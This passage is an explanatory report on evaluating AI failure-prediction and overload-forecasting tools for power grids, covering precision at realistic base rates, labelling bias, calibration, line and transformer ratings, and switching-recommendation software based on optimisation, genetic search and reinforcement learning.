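The 48 per cent reduction is closer to what a grid company cares about, but it is hard to judge without the raw numbers. A drop from 100 failures to 52 would very likely not be luck. A drop from 21 to 11 is also 48 per cent, but chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in 18. Even a drop too large to be chance could come from milder weather or from replacing the oldest transformers. The software covers four operating regions, so introducing it in two of them first would have allowed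 a comparison with the other two.

### From test data to a real fleet

Many published scores come from datasets in which faults are common. On 100 faulty and 100 healthy transformers, a classifier with 95 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-positive rate has a precision of 95 per cent. On the fleet of 10,000, of which 100 are faulty, the same classifier would raise 95 correct warnings and 495 false ones, for a precision of 16 per cent. Ward and colleagues' 85 per cent score is for a different task, identifying which fault a transformer has from gas samples.

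Larger datasets don't necessarily fix this. *Hybrid AI-Subject Matter Expert Solution for Evaluating the Health Index* reports more than 95 per cent accuracy using over 65,600 oil samples. But that is the model's accuracy in estimating a health index, which may itself be poor at predicting failures. The method also refers critical and ambiguous cases to an expert, so a grid company would want to know how many cases are referred and how accurate the model is on the rest.

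EPRI has designed a better test. According to the trade magazine T&D World, it collected more than 640,000 gas records from 46,600 transformers at 27 grid companies. EPRI gives AI developers one part of the data for training and withholds another for evaluation, so they can't tune their models to the evaluation data. It then compares the models' results with those of the IEEE and IEC methods and its own rule-based software, PTX.

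In 2025 EPRI reported that a hybrid of PTX and machine learning had outperformed both PTX and AI alone on a large US fleet. EPRI's *Transmission Asset Management Analytics (P34)* reports that the hybrid predicted failures better and raised fewer false alarms, and lists a first software version for 2026. The hybrid may do better because PTX's rules cover rare faults for which a learned model has few examples. The comparison is some of the most relevant evidence available because it tests machine learning against a serious alternative on real equipment. But EPRI's summary gives no recall, precision or number of failures, so a grid company can't work out how many inspections the hybrid would save.

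### Con Edison's results

Rudin and colleagues checked where each feeder stood in Con Edison's risk ranking just before it failed. By 2008, more than 60 per cent of failures were on the 15 per cent of feeders ranked most at risk, up from less than 30 per cent in 2005. Fewer than 1 per cent were on the quarter ranked least at risk.

A feeder in the riskiest group was therefore about four times as likely to fail as the average feeder. This helps in choosing which cables to replace first, but it is a much weaker reason to disconnect one. Con Edison has a little over 1,000 of these feeders. If two fail on a given day, an average of 1.2 will be among the 150 riskiest, so each of those 150 has less than a 1 per cent chance of failing that day. The result for the safest quarter may be just as useful to a planner, because it shows where maintenance can wait.

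The same team ranked manholes by their risk of fires, explosions and serious smoke. They built the ranking from a database with no records from 2009, then tested it on that year's events in the Bronx. The riskiest 10 per cent, a group of 2,721 manholes, included 8 of the 18 that had a serious event. Inspecting them all would mean about 340 visits for each manhole that had a serious event. Because there were only 18 such manholes, the long-run share in the riskiest 10 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to two-thirds.

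### Waveform monitoring in the field

The evidence for Texas A&M's Distribution Fault Anticipation system is mostly individual cases. T&D World's *Fault Anticipation Improves Operations* describes an early success at Pedernales, a Texas grid company, involving a broken branch hanging on a remote part of a circuit with more than 150 miles of wire.

In one blind study, the system recorded warnings but nobody acted on them. Slides published by CPUC show that it detected a single failing clamp 2,333 times over 21 days. The grid company sent crews out four times during that period, and they had difficulty. The system detected the fault long before the clamp finally failed, but a fair evaluation should count the 2,333 detections as one success because they all came from the same developing failure.

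A case like this can't show how often the system gives false alarms or how many failures it misses. Even a correct warning is useful only if someone can find and fix the fault. Texas A&M Engineering's *Effective Use of Incipient Failure Detection* (2025) includes cases in which grid companies used a warning well and others in which they lost its benefit.

PG&E installed the system on seven circuits in 2019. According to Texas A&M Engineering's *California Utility Boosts Use of Texas A&M Wildfire Prevention Tool* (2021), the results encouraged PG&E to plan for 600 more circuits within three years. By the end of 2025, PG&E had 112 units in total. The slow rollout isn't strong evidence against the system, because budgets or software integration could explain it as easily as disappointing results.

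### PG&E's results for 2025

PG&E now combines several monitoring systems. Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) gives these figures for 2025:

| System | Data source | Scale at the end of 2025 | Useful finds | Fires PG&E believes it avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartDetect | Smart meters | About 5.7 million meters | 662 | 13 |
| Gridscope | Sensors along the line | 20,068 devices | 237 | 2 |
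| Early Fault Detection | Radio-frequency sensors | 536 devices | 50, combined with the row below | 1 |
| Distribution Fault Anticipation | Substation waveform recorders | 112 devices | Included in the row above | 1 |

PG&E's 949 useful finds are not all correctly predicted failures. Its definition of a useful find includes locating a fault after an outage and restoring power faster, and 41 of the SmartDetect finds were cases of energy theft. The report's section on these systems doesn't give the number of false alarms, so readers can't calculate precision from it.

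Some of the finds look like real predictions. T&D World's *PG&E's Continuous Monitoring Center Enhances Grid Safety and Reliability* describes a model that flagged a possible wiring problem. A worker checked and found melted insulation at the transformer, which crews then replaced. The article says PG&E has recorded 1,484 such "good catches" since 2025, but it's impossible to tell from that count whether crews made 2,000 visits or 20,000 to find them.

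PG&E simulated how each of the 17 fires it believes it avoided would have spread, and estimated the total avoided losses at $9.3 million to $17.7 million. This assumes that all 17 would have started. PG&E's equipment started 879 fires in 2025, down from 1,011 in 2024. Chance alone can move a yearly total of that size by about 30 in either direction, so a real reduction of 17 would be hard to detect. PG&E says that a statistically meaningful result will take several fire seasons and that it is too early to calculate benefit-cost ratios.

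An earlier PG&E project, which tried to predict which of 900,000 distribution transformers would fail within 30 days, provides a figure closer to precision. Vanrenen, in *Like a ‘Car Check-Engine Light’*, reports that by October 2021 engineers had reviewed over 200 of the model's predictions and confirmed an anomaly in nearly 70 per cent of them.

The share of flagged transformers that would have failed within 30 days is probably well below 70 per cent, because the engineers were confirming anomalies, and a transformer can run for years with a loose connection. Precision of 70 per cent would be impressive for such a short window, since so few transformers fail in it. If 1 per cent of the transformers fail each year, about 750 fail in a month, and a 5 per cent false-positive rate would produce about 45,000 false warnings. To reach 70 per cent precision, a model with 80 per cent recall could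 falsely flag only about 3 in every 10,000 healthy transformers. The project's recall is unknown, since the engineers reviewed only transformers that the model had flagged.

### Why the records mislead

When crews repair a flagged transformer before it fails, the records can't show whether the warning was right. In the opening example, suppose crews repair 60 of the 80 correctly flagged transformers in time. The records will then show only 40 failures, 20 with a warning and 20 without. Scores calculated from those records would give a recall of 50 per cent and a precision of 3.5 per cent, although the true figures are 80 and 14 per cent.

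Counting every repair as a success causes the opposite error, overstating precision, because old transformers often have something worth fixing. If crews find repairs to make in 200 of the 575 flagged transformers, precision appears to be 35 per cent, but they might have found them just as often in a random sample of transformers of the same age.

Labels affect training as well as testing. According to CPUC, PG&E retrained its transformer model, IONA, on data that included the model's successful interventions from 2023 and 2024, as well as past failures that led to emergency repairs. Including those failures makes sense because the successful interventions only provide examples of problems that the model already finds.

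Dates and descriptions can also be wrong. Some of Con Edison's databases recorded when an event happened, others recorded when someone typed it in, and the time zone was sometimes unclear. Rudin and colleagues found that some of their models made perfect predictions because the consequences of a failure could appear in the data before the failure itself. They also found that the official trouble codes for manhole events often did not match experts' judgement of how serious the events were, and that the dispatchers' free-text notes were more reliable.

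These problems are much smaller when someone can check a model's output directly. A PG&E image model identifies three risky types of wire connector in drone photographs, with a precision of 79 to 94 per cent depending on the type, and an inspector can check each result by looking at the photograph. A prediction that a transformer will fail can't be checked this way once a crew has replaced it, because nobody can observe whether it would have failed.

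To get around this, grid companies can run a new model for a while without acting on its warnings, as in the blind study of the clamp, though they still need to respond to warnings of danger. They can also inspect a random sample of equipment the model didn't flag, to estimate how many defects it misses. And they can compare treated equipment with similar equipment they left alone.

Con Edison used a high-voltage test that deliberately stresses feeders so that weak parts fail during the test rather than in service. Rudin and colleagues compared the tested feeders with an untested control group that Con Edison had scored as equally at risk. Without the control group, each weak part that failed during a test would have looked like a success. The feeders tested with direct current did no better than the control group, so Con Edison switched to modified and alternating-current tests, which eventually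 did better.

### Measuring lead time, calibration and cost

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose a model correctly predicts 80 out of 100 failures, but 30 of those warnings come less than two weeks before the failure. If a repair takes two weeks to arrange, the model's recall is 80 per cent but its usable recall is 50 per cent. Evaluators should therefore report recall at several lead times, such as a day, two weeks and three months.

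Con Edison's feeder model updates every four hours, and its published scores use the ranking just before each failure. They show that the ranking can help a control-room operator decide where to direct resources today, but not that it would have picked the same feeders in time for a spring replacement programme. For manholes, the team first tried to predict events about 60 days ahead, but the timing was too hard to predict, so they used a one-year period instead.

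EPRI tests lead time without waiting for transformers to fail. According to its *Research Status & Deliverables*, it adds gas readings from laboratory faults to real field data and checks whether its algorithm detects the fault in time. The field data contain noise and gaps that a laboratory experiment would lack, and the evaluators know exactly when the added fault begins. EPRI separately uses field data to check for false alarms.

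The time available also depends on how quickly the grid company responds. Filsinger Energy Partners describe a fuse that failed and started a fire 12 days after PG&E opened a repair order for it. Repair orders in that category typically allow a year. A better model would have helped only if it had led PG&E to make the repair sooner.

Forecasts are calibrated if they match how often failures happen, so about 2 per cent of transformers with a 2 per cent forecast should fail. Checking this requires data on many transformers. Among 500 with that forecast, the expected number of failures is 10, but anything from 4 to 16 would be unsurprising, so one grid company may need several years of its own records or records from other companies.

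A model can rank equipment well and still be badly calibrated. *Using Machine Learning to Predict Ratio Transformer Failure* (Thaikkat, Dechiaro and colleagues, 2021) evaluated models for National Grid's network in upstate New York partly by their concordance index, the share of comparable pairs in which the transformer that failed first had the higher predicted risk. The index measures only ranking, so doubling every predicted risk would not change it. The team also had to correct miscalibration caused by an unbalanced dataset.

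Developers can cause the same problem by training on equal numbers of failed and healthy transformers. In a fleet where 1 per cent fail, an otherwise accurate model trained this way gives odds of failure that are 99 times too high. A forecast of 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, should be odds of 1 to 11, a probability of about 8 per cent. The transformers are still ranked correctly by risk, but a planner who took the 90 per cent literally might disconnect the transformer.

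Cost comparisons should measure the model against what the grid company would otherwise have done. If the company inspected 575 transformers at random, it would expect to find about 6 of the 100 that are going to fail. If it inspected the oldest 575 and found 40, the model's 80 would be a gain of 40. Evaluators should then subtract the cost of the software, the sensors and any extra outages from the value of that gain.

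A prototype planning tool at Con Edison did part of this calculation. It estimated that replacing 34 of the riskiest cable sections on one Brooklyn feeder would cost $650,000 and increase the average time between failures from 140 to 192 days, or about 0.7 fewer failures a year. Whether this is worth $650,000 depends on how long the improvement lasts and how much a failure costs, including the small chance that it causes other failures.

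## How do models forecast an overload?

To forecast an overload, a model predicts both how much power will flow through a line or transformer and how much that equipment will be able to carry. Both depend on the weather, which often raises the load and lowers the capacity at the same time. On a hot, still evening, people use more air conditioning while the lines have little wind to cool them.

### Forecasting demand, sun and wind

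A demand model learns from past records how consumption varies with temperature, time of day, day of the week and holidays. It then predicts demand from the weather forecast and the calendar. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes how the company, which manages about 90 per cent of Texas's load, forecasts two newer quantities: the charge in grid batteries and the demand of large flexible customers. The software averages the forecasts of seven models, most of them built from decision trees. A neural network designed for sequences adds a separate forecast for some extreme weather. The forecasts cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps.

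Wind output is harder to forecast because the power in the wind grows with the cube of its speed. If the forecast is 8 metres per second and the wind blows at 8.8, a turbine running below its maximum output produces about a third more power than expected. For solar farms, forecasters know the sun's exact position but have to estimate the cloud cover, and output can fall very quickly in the evening.

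PJM, which runs the transmission grid in all or part of 13 US states, had several such evenings in July 2026. According to *System Operations Report* (Smoker and Kimmel, 2026), PJM lost about 2,400 megawatts of solar output in 15 minutes on 5 July, and more than 1,000 megawatts earlier than forecast on 8 July. Solar contributed to a shortage of reserves on both days.

PJM also publishes the average error of its demand forecasts. These figures come from Smoker and Kimmel for July 2026 and from earlier monthly reports by Smith and Kimmel for October 2025, January 2026 and June 2026:

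| Month | Average error, all hours | Average error at the daily peak |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.02% | 1.26% |
| January 2026 | 1.73% | 1.87% |
| June 2026 | 1.63% | 2.09% |
| July 2026 | 1.60% | 1.77% |

These forecasts are good on average, but their errors are much larger in extreme weather. During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, PJM expected demand to pass its winter record of 147 gigawatts. Monitoring Analytics (2026), PJM's independent market monitor, reports that demand stayed below 140 gigawatts. On 27 January, PJM's day-ahead forecast was 7.65 per cent too high at the peak, mainly because the weather was much warmer than predicted, which a demand model can't correct for.

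FactSet, a data company, found that PJM, ERCOT and MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, all forecast demand in Fern's peak hours 5 to 12 per cent too high. It suggests that grid companies have an incentive to forecast high because a shortfall is worse than a surplus. Part of the gap in Texas arose because ERCOT's forecast of about 84,500 megawatts assumed no demand reductions, and several types of large customer then cut their use (ERCOT, 2026).

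A forecast that is too low can cause operators to miss an overload, while one that is too high mostly leads to unnecessary precautions. In July 2026, PJM's forecast of peak demand was off by more than 3 per cent on seven days. It was too low on four of those days, mostly because of unexpected heat. On 28 July, the average error for the day was 0.05 per cent, but the forecast for the peak was 3.4 per cent too low.

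The forecast error for a whole region is also a poor guide to the error on one line. If a forecast of demand is 500 megawatts too high in the west and 500 too low in the east, the total is right but the predicted flow on the lines between them is wrong. New data centres make this problem worse. A 300-megawatt data centre is about 0.2 per cent of a 150-gigawatt regional peak, but it may be most of the load on the lines that feed it.

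Such loads are hard to forecast because it is unclear how quickly they will increase their demand and how much of that demand is firm, according to Boyd (2026) of PJM. PJM now plans to publish a report every May on the accuracy of its long-term data-centre forecasts. Those forecasts can change a lot in a year. *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2026) shows that PJM lowered its forecast for 2027 by about 5,800 megawatts and raised the one for 2039 by about 11,500. Power Magazine reports that stricter vetting of data-centre requests was one reason for the near-term cut.

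### From demand to line flows

Software divides the forecast demand and generation among the points of the grid, includes any planned outages, and runs a power flow for each future hour. It then repeats the calculation with each element removed, to check the N-1 rule. A fast approximation uses the fact that a lost line's power shifts to the remaining lines in nearly fixed proportions:

$$f_l' = f_l + d_{lk}\,f_k$$

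Here $f_l$ and $f_k$ are the flows on lines $l$ and $k$ before the outage, $d_{lk}$ is the share of line $k$'s flow that moves to line $l$, and $f_l'$ is the flow on line $l$ after line $k$ trips. Suppose line A is forecast to carry 300 megawatts at six o'clock and line B 200, and 60 per cent of B's flow would move to A if B tripped. A would then carry 420 megawatts. If A's emergency rating is 400, the forecast shows a breach of the N-1 rule.

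The approximation ignores voltage and reactive power, so grid companies also run full alternating-current power flows. These take longer because the software has to solve nonlinear equations by repeatedly correcting an estimate. *Enhancing Power Flow Estimation with Topology-Aware Gated Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that MISO checks more than 10,000 possible outages every five minutes, or over 120,000 power flows an hour. A forecast that checked 10,000 outages for each of the next 24 hours under 100 weather scenarios would take 24 million power flows.

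When the check finds an overload that would be hard to relieve, PJM can warn that it may have to cut off some local customers if a particular outage occurs. It issued 104 of these warnings in July 2026, compared with 22 in January.

### Faster screening with neural networks

A neural network can learn to estimate the result of a power-flow calculation from solved examples, sometimes millions but often far fewer. Graph neural networks suit the task because their structure follows the grid's topology. Each substation or other connection point starts with a list of numbers describing its load, generation and voltage settings. In each layer, the neural network updates these numbers using those of neighbouring points and the properties of the connecting lines. After several layers, it converts them into voltages, from which software can calculate the flows. To simulate a line outage, the software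 deletes that line from the graph.

In the simplest graph neural network, information moves only one connection per layer, so a network with four layers can't account for a generator ten connections away. To get around this limit, *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) adds a component that shares information across the whole grid. It also trains on a small set of high-impact outages rather than all of them. Networks are still less accurate in unusual conditions. In *A Hybrid GNN-LSE Method for Fast, Robust, and Physically-Consistent AC Power Flow* (2025), the network's errors grew when demand rose to between 120 and 150 per cent of normal, and also in a test on 100 single-line outages.

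The average error can hide a more serious problem. Yang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *PhyPro-FM*, tested several models on outages that weren't in the training data. These are the results for single outages on a simulated grid with 3,012 connection points, converted to megawatts on the usual base of 100 megawatts per unit:

| Method | Average error per line | Average error on the worst line |
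|---|---|---|
| Linear approximation | 78 MW | 21,200 MW |
| GENCO, from IBM | 85 MW | 4,140 MW |
| GridSFM, from Microsoft | 18 MW | 2,270 MW |
| PhyPro-FM | 0.3 MW | 6 MW |

The huge errors come largely from connections with almost no impedance. The flow on a line is roughly the difference in voltage angle between its ends divided by its reactance, which is the main part of its impedance. GridSFM's average angle error was about 0.0005 radians. An error of that size in the angle difference changes the estimated flow by 1 megawatt on a line with a reactance of 0.05 per unit, and by 1,000 megawatts on a connection with a reactance of 0.00005 per unit.

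PhyPro-FM avoids this by calculating the flow on such connections from the power entering and leaving one end. Yang and colleagues also penalised errors in line flows when training it, but they trained the rival models only to match voltages and angles, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do. When they trained PhyPro-FM the same way as its rivals, its error on the worst line rose to 48 megawatts. All the tests used simulated grids. The model needed about 1,000 examples from a new grid to reach an accuracy that Yang and colleagues considered acceptable for engineering use.

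The safest way to use such a model is to let it narrow down the outages, then run a full power flow on those that might overload a line. If the model's error is reliably below 6 megawatts on every line and a line's limit is 400 megawatts, the software needs to recheck only the outages with an estimated flow above 394 megawatts on that line. If the error could be 1,000 megawatts, the software has to recheck every outage, and the model saves no time.

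### How much a line can carry

A line's temperature settles where the heat it gains equals the heat it loses. At the highest permitted temperature, the current is

$$I_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{q_c + q_r - q_s}{R}}$$

where $q_c$ is the heat the air carries away from each metre, $q_r$ is the heat the metal radiates, $q_s$ is the heat it absorbs from the sun, and $R$ is its resistance per metre.

The permitted temperature often depends on how far the conductor sags. Suppose a conductor hangs between two towers 300 metres apart and sags 8 metres in the middle. Heating it by 50 °C lengthens it by only about 29 centimetres but increases the sag by about 1.8 metres, which may bring it dangerously close to a tree. The real increase is a little smaller, because the looser conductor is under less tension and shrinks slightly.

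A static rating always assumes bad conditions, such as 40 °C air, strong sun and little wind. An ambient-adjusted rating uses the forecast air temperature instead. A conductor limited to 100 °C can be 60 degrees hotter than the air on a 40-degree day and 75 degrees hotter on a 25-degree day. It can therefore lose about 25 per cent more heat on the cooler day, and since heating grows with the square of the current, it can carry about 12 per cent more current.

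A dynamic rating also accounts for wind and sometimes sunshine, using forecasts or sensors on the line. Doubling the wind speed increases the cooling from the air by roughly 40 per cent, which allows almost 20 per cent more current. The wind has to reach the whole line, though, because one sheltered span can overheat while the rest stays cool. On a calm, hot day a dynamic rating can be lower than the static one, which is when a correct rating matters most.

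ACORE (2026), a US renewable-energy trade body, estimates that ambient-adjusted ratings often add 5 to 15 per cent to a line's capacity and dynamic ratings 10 to 40 per cent or more. Ampacimon, a grid technology company, puts the gain from ambient-adjusted ratings alone at 15 to 40 per cent, according to Utility Dive. The gain depends on how the line was rated before. PJM already adjusted its ratings for temperature, according to Transformer Magazine, so its latest change probably added less than either estimate.

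In the United States, FERC's *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), usually called Order 881, requires ambient-adjusted ratings. According to *FERC Order 881 Markets Implementation Update and Extension Request* (Fernandez, 2025), the rule calls for hourly ratings for the next ten days and at least four seasonal ratings a year for periods beyond that. The original deadline was July 2025, but FERC granted many extensions. On 4 March 2026, PJM became the first regional grid company to adopt the ratings fully.

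Utility Dive reported that month that the Southwest Power Pool planned to follow on 1 September, ISO New England on 15 December and California's grid company on 17 December. New York and MISO have until the end of 2028. In a statement on MISO's extension, a FERC commissioner accepted that the delays were industry-wide and asked MISO to act as soon as the software was available. Order 881 doesn't require ratings that respond to wind. In *Implementation of Dynamic Line Ratings* (2024), an advance notice that comes before any formal proposal, FERC sought comments on requiring them for certain lines.

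### How hot a transformer can run

The load a transformer can carry depends mainly on the temperature of its hot spot, the hottest part of the winding, where the paper insulation ages fastest. Models estimate this temperature by adding the air temperature, the rise of the oil above the air, and the rise of the hot spot above the oil. The oil can take hours to warm up, so the forecast has to include the load earlier in the day. If the oil is at 60 °C and a heavier load would eventually bring it to 90 °C, it may reach only about 69 °C after an hour.

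The engineering association IEEE gives a formula for how fast the insulation ages at a hot-spot temperature of $T$ degrees Celsius, compared with 110 °C:

$$F = \exp\left(\frac{15000}{383} - \frac{15000}{T+273}\right)$$

At 110 °C the two fractions are equal, so $F$ is 1. At 120 °C they are 39.16 and 38.17, so $F = e^{0.997} \approx 2.7$, and the insulation ages about 2.7 times as fast as at 110 °C. At 90 °C, $F$ is 0.12.

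The duration of an overload therefore matters as much as its size. Insulation that spends four hours at 120 °C and twenty at 90 °C ages about as much in that day as it would in 13 hours at 110 °C. A grid company might reasonably accept that on a rare hot evening. However, the formula covers only gradual ageing. At much higher temperatures, gas bubbles can form in the insulation and cause it to fail at once.

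### The chance of an overload

A single forecast of 460 megawatts on a line rated at 500 seems safe, but the real flow could be higher. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of an overload is

$$P(\text{overload}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $r$ is the rating, $\mu$ the expected flow, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the error, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 25 megawatts, the rating is 1.6 standard deviations above the expected flow, and the chance of an overload is about 5.5 per cent.

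A weather-based rating is uncertain too. If its standard deviation is 20 megawatts and its errors are independent of the flow's, the combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{25^2+20^2} \approx 32$ megawatts, and the chance of an overload rises to 10.6 per cent. If the errors have a correlation of −0.5, because unexpected heat tends to raise the flow and lower the rating, the chance rises to about 15 per cent. Leaving out both the rating's uncertainty and this correlation would make the risk look about a third of its real size.

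Later forecasts are usually more precise. Suppose a forecast made two hours ahead gives an expected flow of 475 megawatts with a standard deviation of 10, and the rating is known to be 500. The expected flow is closer to the limit than in the earlier forecast, but the chance of an overload is only 0.6 per cent. However, if operators wait for the later forecast, it may be too late to start a power station.

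The standard deviation also has to change with the weather. If PJM's peak errors always followed a normal distribution with October 2025's average of 1.26 per cent, an error as large as the one on 27 January would occur less than once in 2,000 years. A model that took its standard deviation from mild months would greatly underestimate the chance of large errors in a storm.

### Choosing when to act

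Someone still has to decide how high the chance must be before the grid company acts. Suppose a model makes forecasts for 1,000 evenings, and they turn out to be perfectly calibrated:

| Forecast chance of overload | Evenings | Overloads |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 16 |
| 10% | 120 | 12 |
| 30% | 60 | 18 |
| 70% | 20 | 14 |

If the grid company acts only when the forecast chance of an overload is at least 70 per cent, it acts needlessly on 6 evenings but misses 46 of the 60 overloads. With a threshold of 30 per cent, it acts needlessly on 48 evenings and misses 28 overloads. With a threshold of 10 per cent, it acts needlessly on 156 evenings and misses 16 overloads.

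If acting costs $C$ and prevents an overload that would cost $L$, it is worth acting when the chance of an overload exceeds $C/L$. If each action costs $4,000 and each missed overload costs $50,000, the break-even chance is 8 per cent, so the grid company should act on all forecasts of 10 per cent or more. Over the 1,000 evenings, this would cost $1.6 million, including the missed overloads, compared with $2.38 million if the company acted only on forecasts of 70 per cent or more. If a missed overload cost $10,000, the break-even chance would be 40 per cent, and the company should act on only the 20 riskiest evenings.

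## How does software find a switching action to recommend?

When an overload is likely enough to justify acting, the grid company needs a way to relieve it. One option is redispatch, which means paying some power stations to produce more and others to produce less. Switching is usually much cheaper because it uses existing breakers. These can often withstand tens of thousands of operations, according to *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026). The hard part is finding a topology that relieves the overload without causing a worse problem.

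### A three-node example

Suppose three lines with equal reactance connect A to B, A to C, and C to B, and 150 megawatts flows from power stations at A to customers at B. The route through C has twice the reactance of the direct line, so it carries half as much power, 50 megawatts compared with 100 on the direct line. If line A-C can carry only 45 megawatts, it is overloaded by 5 megawatts.

Opening C-B removes the overload because power can no longer flow from A to B through C. Line A-B then carries all 150 megawatts, which we assume is within its limit. Redispatch would require moving 15 megawatts of generation from A to B, because any change in the transfer changes the flow on A-C by only a third as much.

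The switching action looks worse once we consider what happens if a line trips:

| | C-B closed | C-B open |
|---|---|---|
| Flow on A-B | 100 MW | 150 MW |
| Flow on A-C (limit 45 MW) | 50 MW | 0 MW |
| If A-B trips | 150 MW shifts to A-C, which probably trips too | B loses all supply at once |
| If A-C trips | A-B carries 150 MW, and C still has a connection through B | A-B carries 150 MW, and C loses its connection |

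Neither topology meets the N-1 rule. Losing A-B would black out B if C-B were open, but with C-B closed, B could keep 45 megawatts of supply if the grid company cut the rest of the demand fast enough. Unless A-C has a higher emergency rating, meeting the rule with these lines requires sending at most 45 megawatts from A to B and generating the other 105 at B.

A program that looked only at present flows would recommend opening C-B. To find the danger, it would also have to simulate the loss of each line, which would require several power flow calculations for every action it considered.

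### Why the search is hard

Each switch can be open or closed, so $n$ switches have $2^n$ combinations. With one switch per line, three lines have 8 combinations, 20 lines have about a million, and 186 lines have about $10^{56}$.

Splitting substations adds many more options. If a substation connects $n$ lines, generators and loads, and each can go on either of two busbars, there are $2^{n-1}$ arrangements. The exponent is $n-1$ because swapping the two busbars gives the same arrangement. A substation with ten connections has 512 arrangements, and two such substations together have 262,144 combinations. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) gives an upper bound of $2^{532}$ arrangements, or about $10^{160}$, for a test grid with 186 lines.

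The software also has to check each candidate against possible outages, often for every hour of the next day. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026) note in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly.

Developers therefore limit the search, for example to opening at most three lines at once. With 186 lines, that leaves only about 1.07 million combinations. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a review by the company that runs Britain's electricity system, finds that each extra simultaneous action adds less benefit, while the computation required grows exponentially. Some university studies suggest that unrestricted switching could halve the cost of managing congestion, but NESO considers this impractical because a control room couldn't carry out so many actions at once.

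NESO and other grid companies usually make one planned topology change, or occasionally two. NESO estimates that combining two or three could cut its balancing costs by another 1 to 3 per cent, worth up to about £75 million a year. The actions in such a combination must all be carried out, because the benefit is calculated for the full set. If a control-room operator carries out two of three recommended actions and the third breaker fails to move, the calculation does not apply to the resulting topology.

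### Optimisation and expert rules

Mathematical optimisation represents each line switch by a variable $z_l$, which is 1 if the switch is closed and 0 if it is open. In a simple version, the solver chooses the switch positions, generator outputs $p_g$ and voltage angles $\theta$ that minimise the cost of generation:

$$\min \sum_g c_g p_g \quad \text{subject to} \quad |f_l| \le z_l F_l, \quad |f_l - b_l(\theta_i-\theta_j)| \le M(1-z_l)$$

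Power must also balance at every node. Here $c_g$ is a generator's cost per megawatt, $f_l$ is the flow on line $l$ between nodes $i$ and $j$, $F_l$ is its limit, $b_l$ is the inverse of its reactance, and $M$ is a large number. If the switch is closed, the last condition makes the flow equal $b_l$ times the difference between the voltage angles at the line's two ends. If it is open, the flow must be zero and the angles can differ freely.

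To avoid trying every combination, the solver first lets the switches take impossible values such as 0.4. This makes the problem easy and gives a lower limit on the cost of any real solution. The solver then fixes switches at 0 or 1, one after another, and abandons any partial choice that can't beat the best complete solution found so far. When it stops, it can report how far its answer could be from the best one. These methods often take too long on large grids, and every outage the solver has to consider makes the problem bigger.

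The best topology also changes with the weather and demand. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026) compares the original topology of a test grid with the four alternatives that came up most often over 365 time steps. One alternative was cheapest when demand was high and wind was low, while the original topology was usually the best choice when demand was low. A bad wind forecast can therefore lead an optimiser to choose the wrong topology even if it solves its equations correctly.

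Expert rules take much less computing. Following one, the software might recommend opening a particular bus coupler when a nearby line reaches 95 per cent of its limit. NESO found that some software vendors build such rules from the experience of control-room staff. Engineers can test a rule in advance, and operators can easily understand it. But a rule written for the grid's normal layout may fail when a line is out for repair, and rules cover only the problems that someone thought of.

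### Searching by simulation

A third approach is to propose many topologies, calculate what each would do, and keep the best. Westerbeck and colleagues describe a tool of this kind, which Elia Group, the parent company of the Belgian transmission grid company, has released as open-source software. It works in three stages:

1. An importer lists the possible actions at each substation. It discards any that would cut off part of the grid, either immediately or after one more outage. This would rule out opening C-B in the three-node example, because losing A-B would then isolate B.
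2. A genetic algorithm makes random changes to combinations of these actions and keeps the ones that work well. It uses an approximate power flow on graphics processors, which lets it test tens of thousands of topologies per second.
3. A full alternating-current power flow checks the most promising candidates.

The third stage is needed to catch errors in the approximate power flow. NESO reports that such approximations are typically within 1 to 2 per cent of the full calculation, but the error can reach about 25 per cent. The full calculation takes about 18 times as long on a network the size of Britain's.

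One of the scores that the genetic algorithm tries to reduce is the total overload after the worst outage for each line:

$$\lambda = \sum_e \max(0,\; f_e^{\max}-F_e)$$

Here $f_e^{\max}$ is the largest flow on line $e$ after any single outage, and $F_e$ is the line's limit. In the three-node example with C-B closed, losing A-B would put 150 megawatts on A-C, so $\lambda$ is 105 if the other two lines have enough capacity. Moving 15 megawatts of generation to B would clear the visible overload, but $\lambda$ would still be 90.

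The algorithm groups candidates by how many lines they open, how many substations they split and how many connections they move, and keeps good ones in each group rather than only the one with the best score. Planners can then compare the best plan that splits one substation with the best plan that splits three. This is useful because each split takes the grid further from the topology the staff know and usually makes it less secure.

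The whole process takes less than 15 minutes. Planners in Germany have about 45 minutes to choose a topology, and those in Belgium aim to do so in under 30, so they have some time left to review the results. They need this time because the tool doesn't check short-circuit currents or whether the generators will stay synchronized.

The AlphaZero system from 2022 also searches by simulation, but uses a neural network to choose which actions to try first. When grid conditions become unsafe, the software simulates sequences of promising actions and shows the control-room operator those that should bring the grid back within limits.

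### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does most of the work in advance. A program, called an agent, controls a simulated grid many thousands of times and receives a reward $r_t$ at each step, for example for keeping the lines within their limits. Training adjusts the agent to increase the expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count a little more. Once trained, the agent can choose an action in milliseconds. The training pays off only if the real situation resembles the simulated ones.

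Agents often learn to do nothing. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) explains that the normal topology is satisfactory most of the time and that better ones are rare. An agent that tries random switching mostly makes things worse, so it learns to stop switching before it finds the few actions that help.

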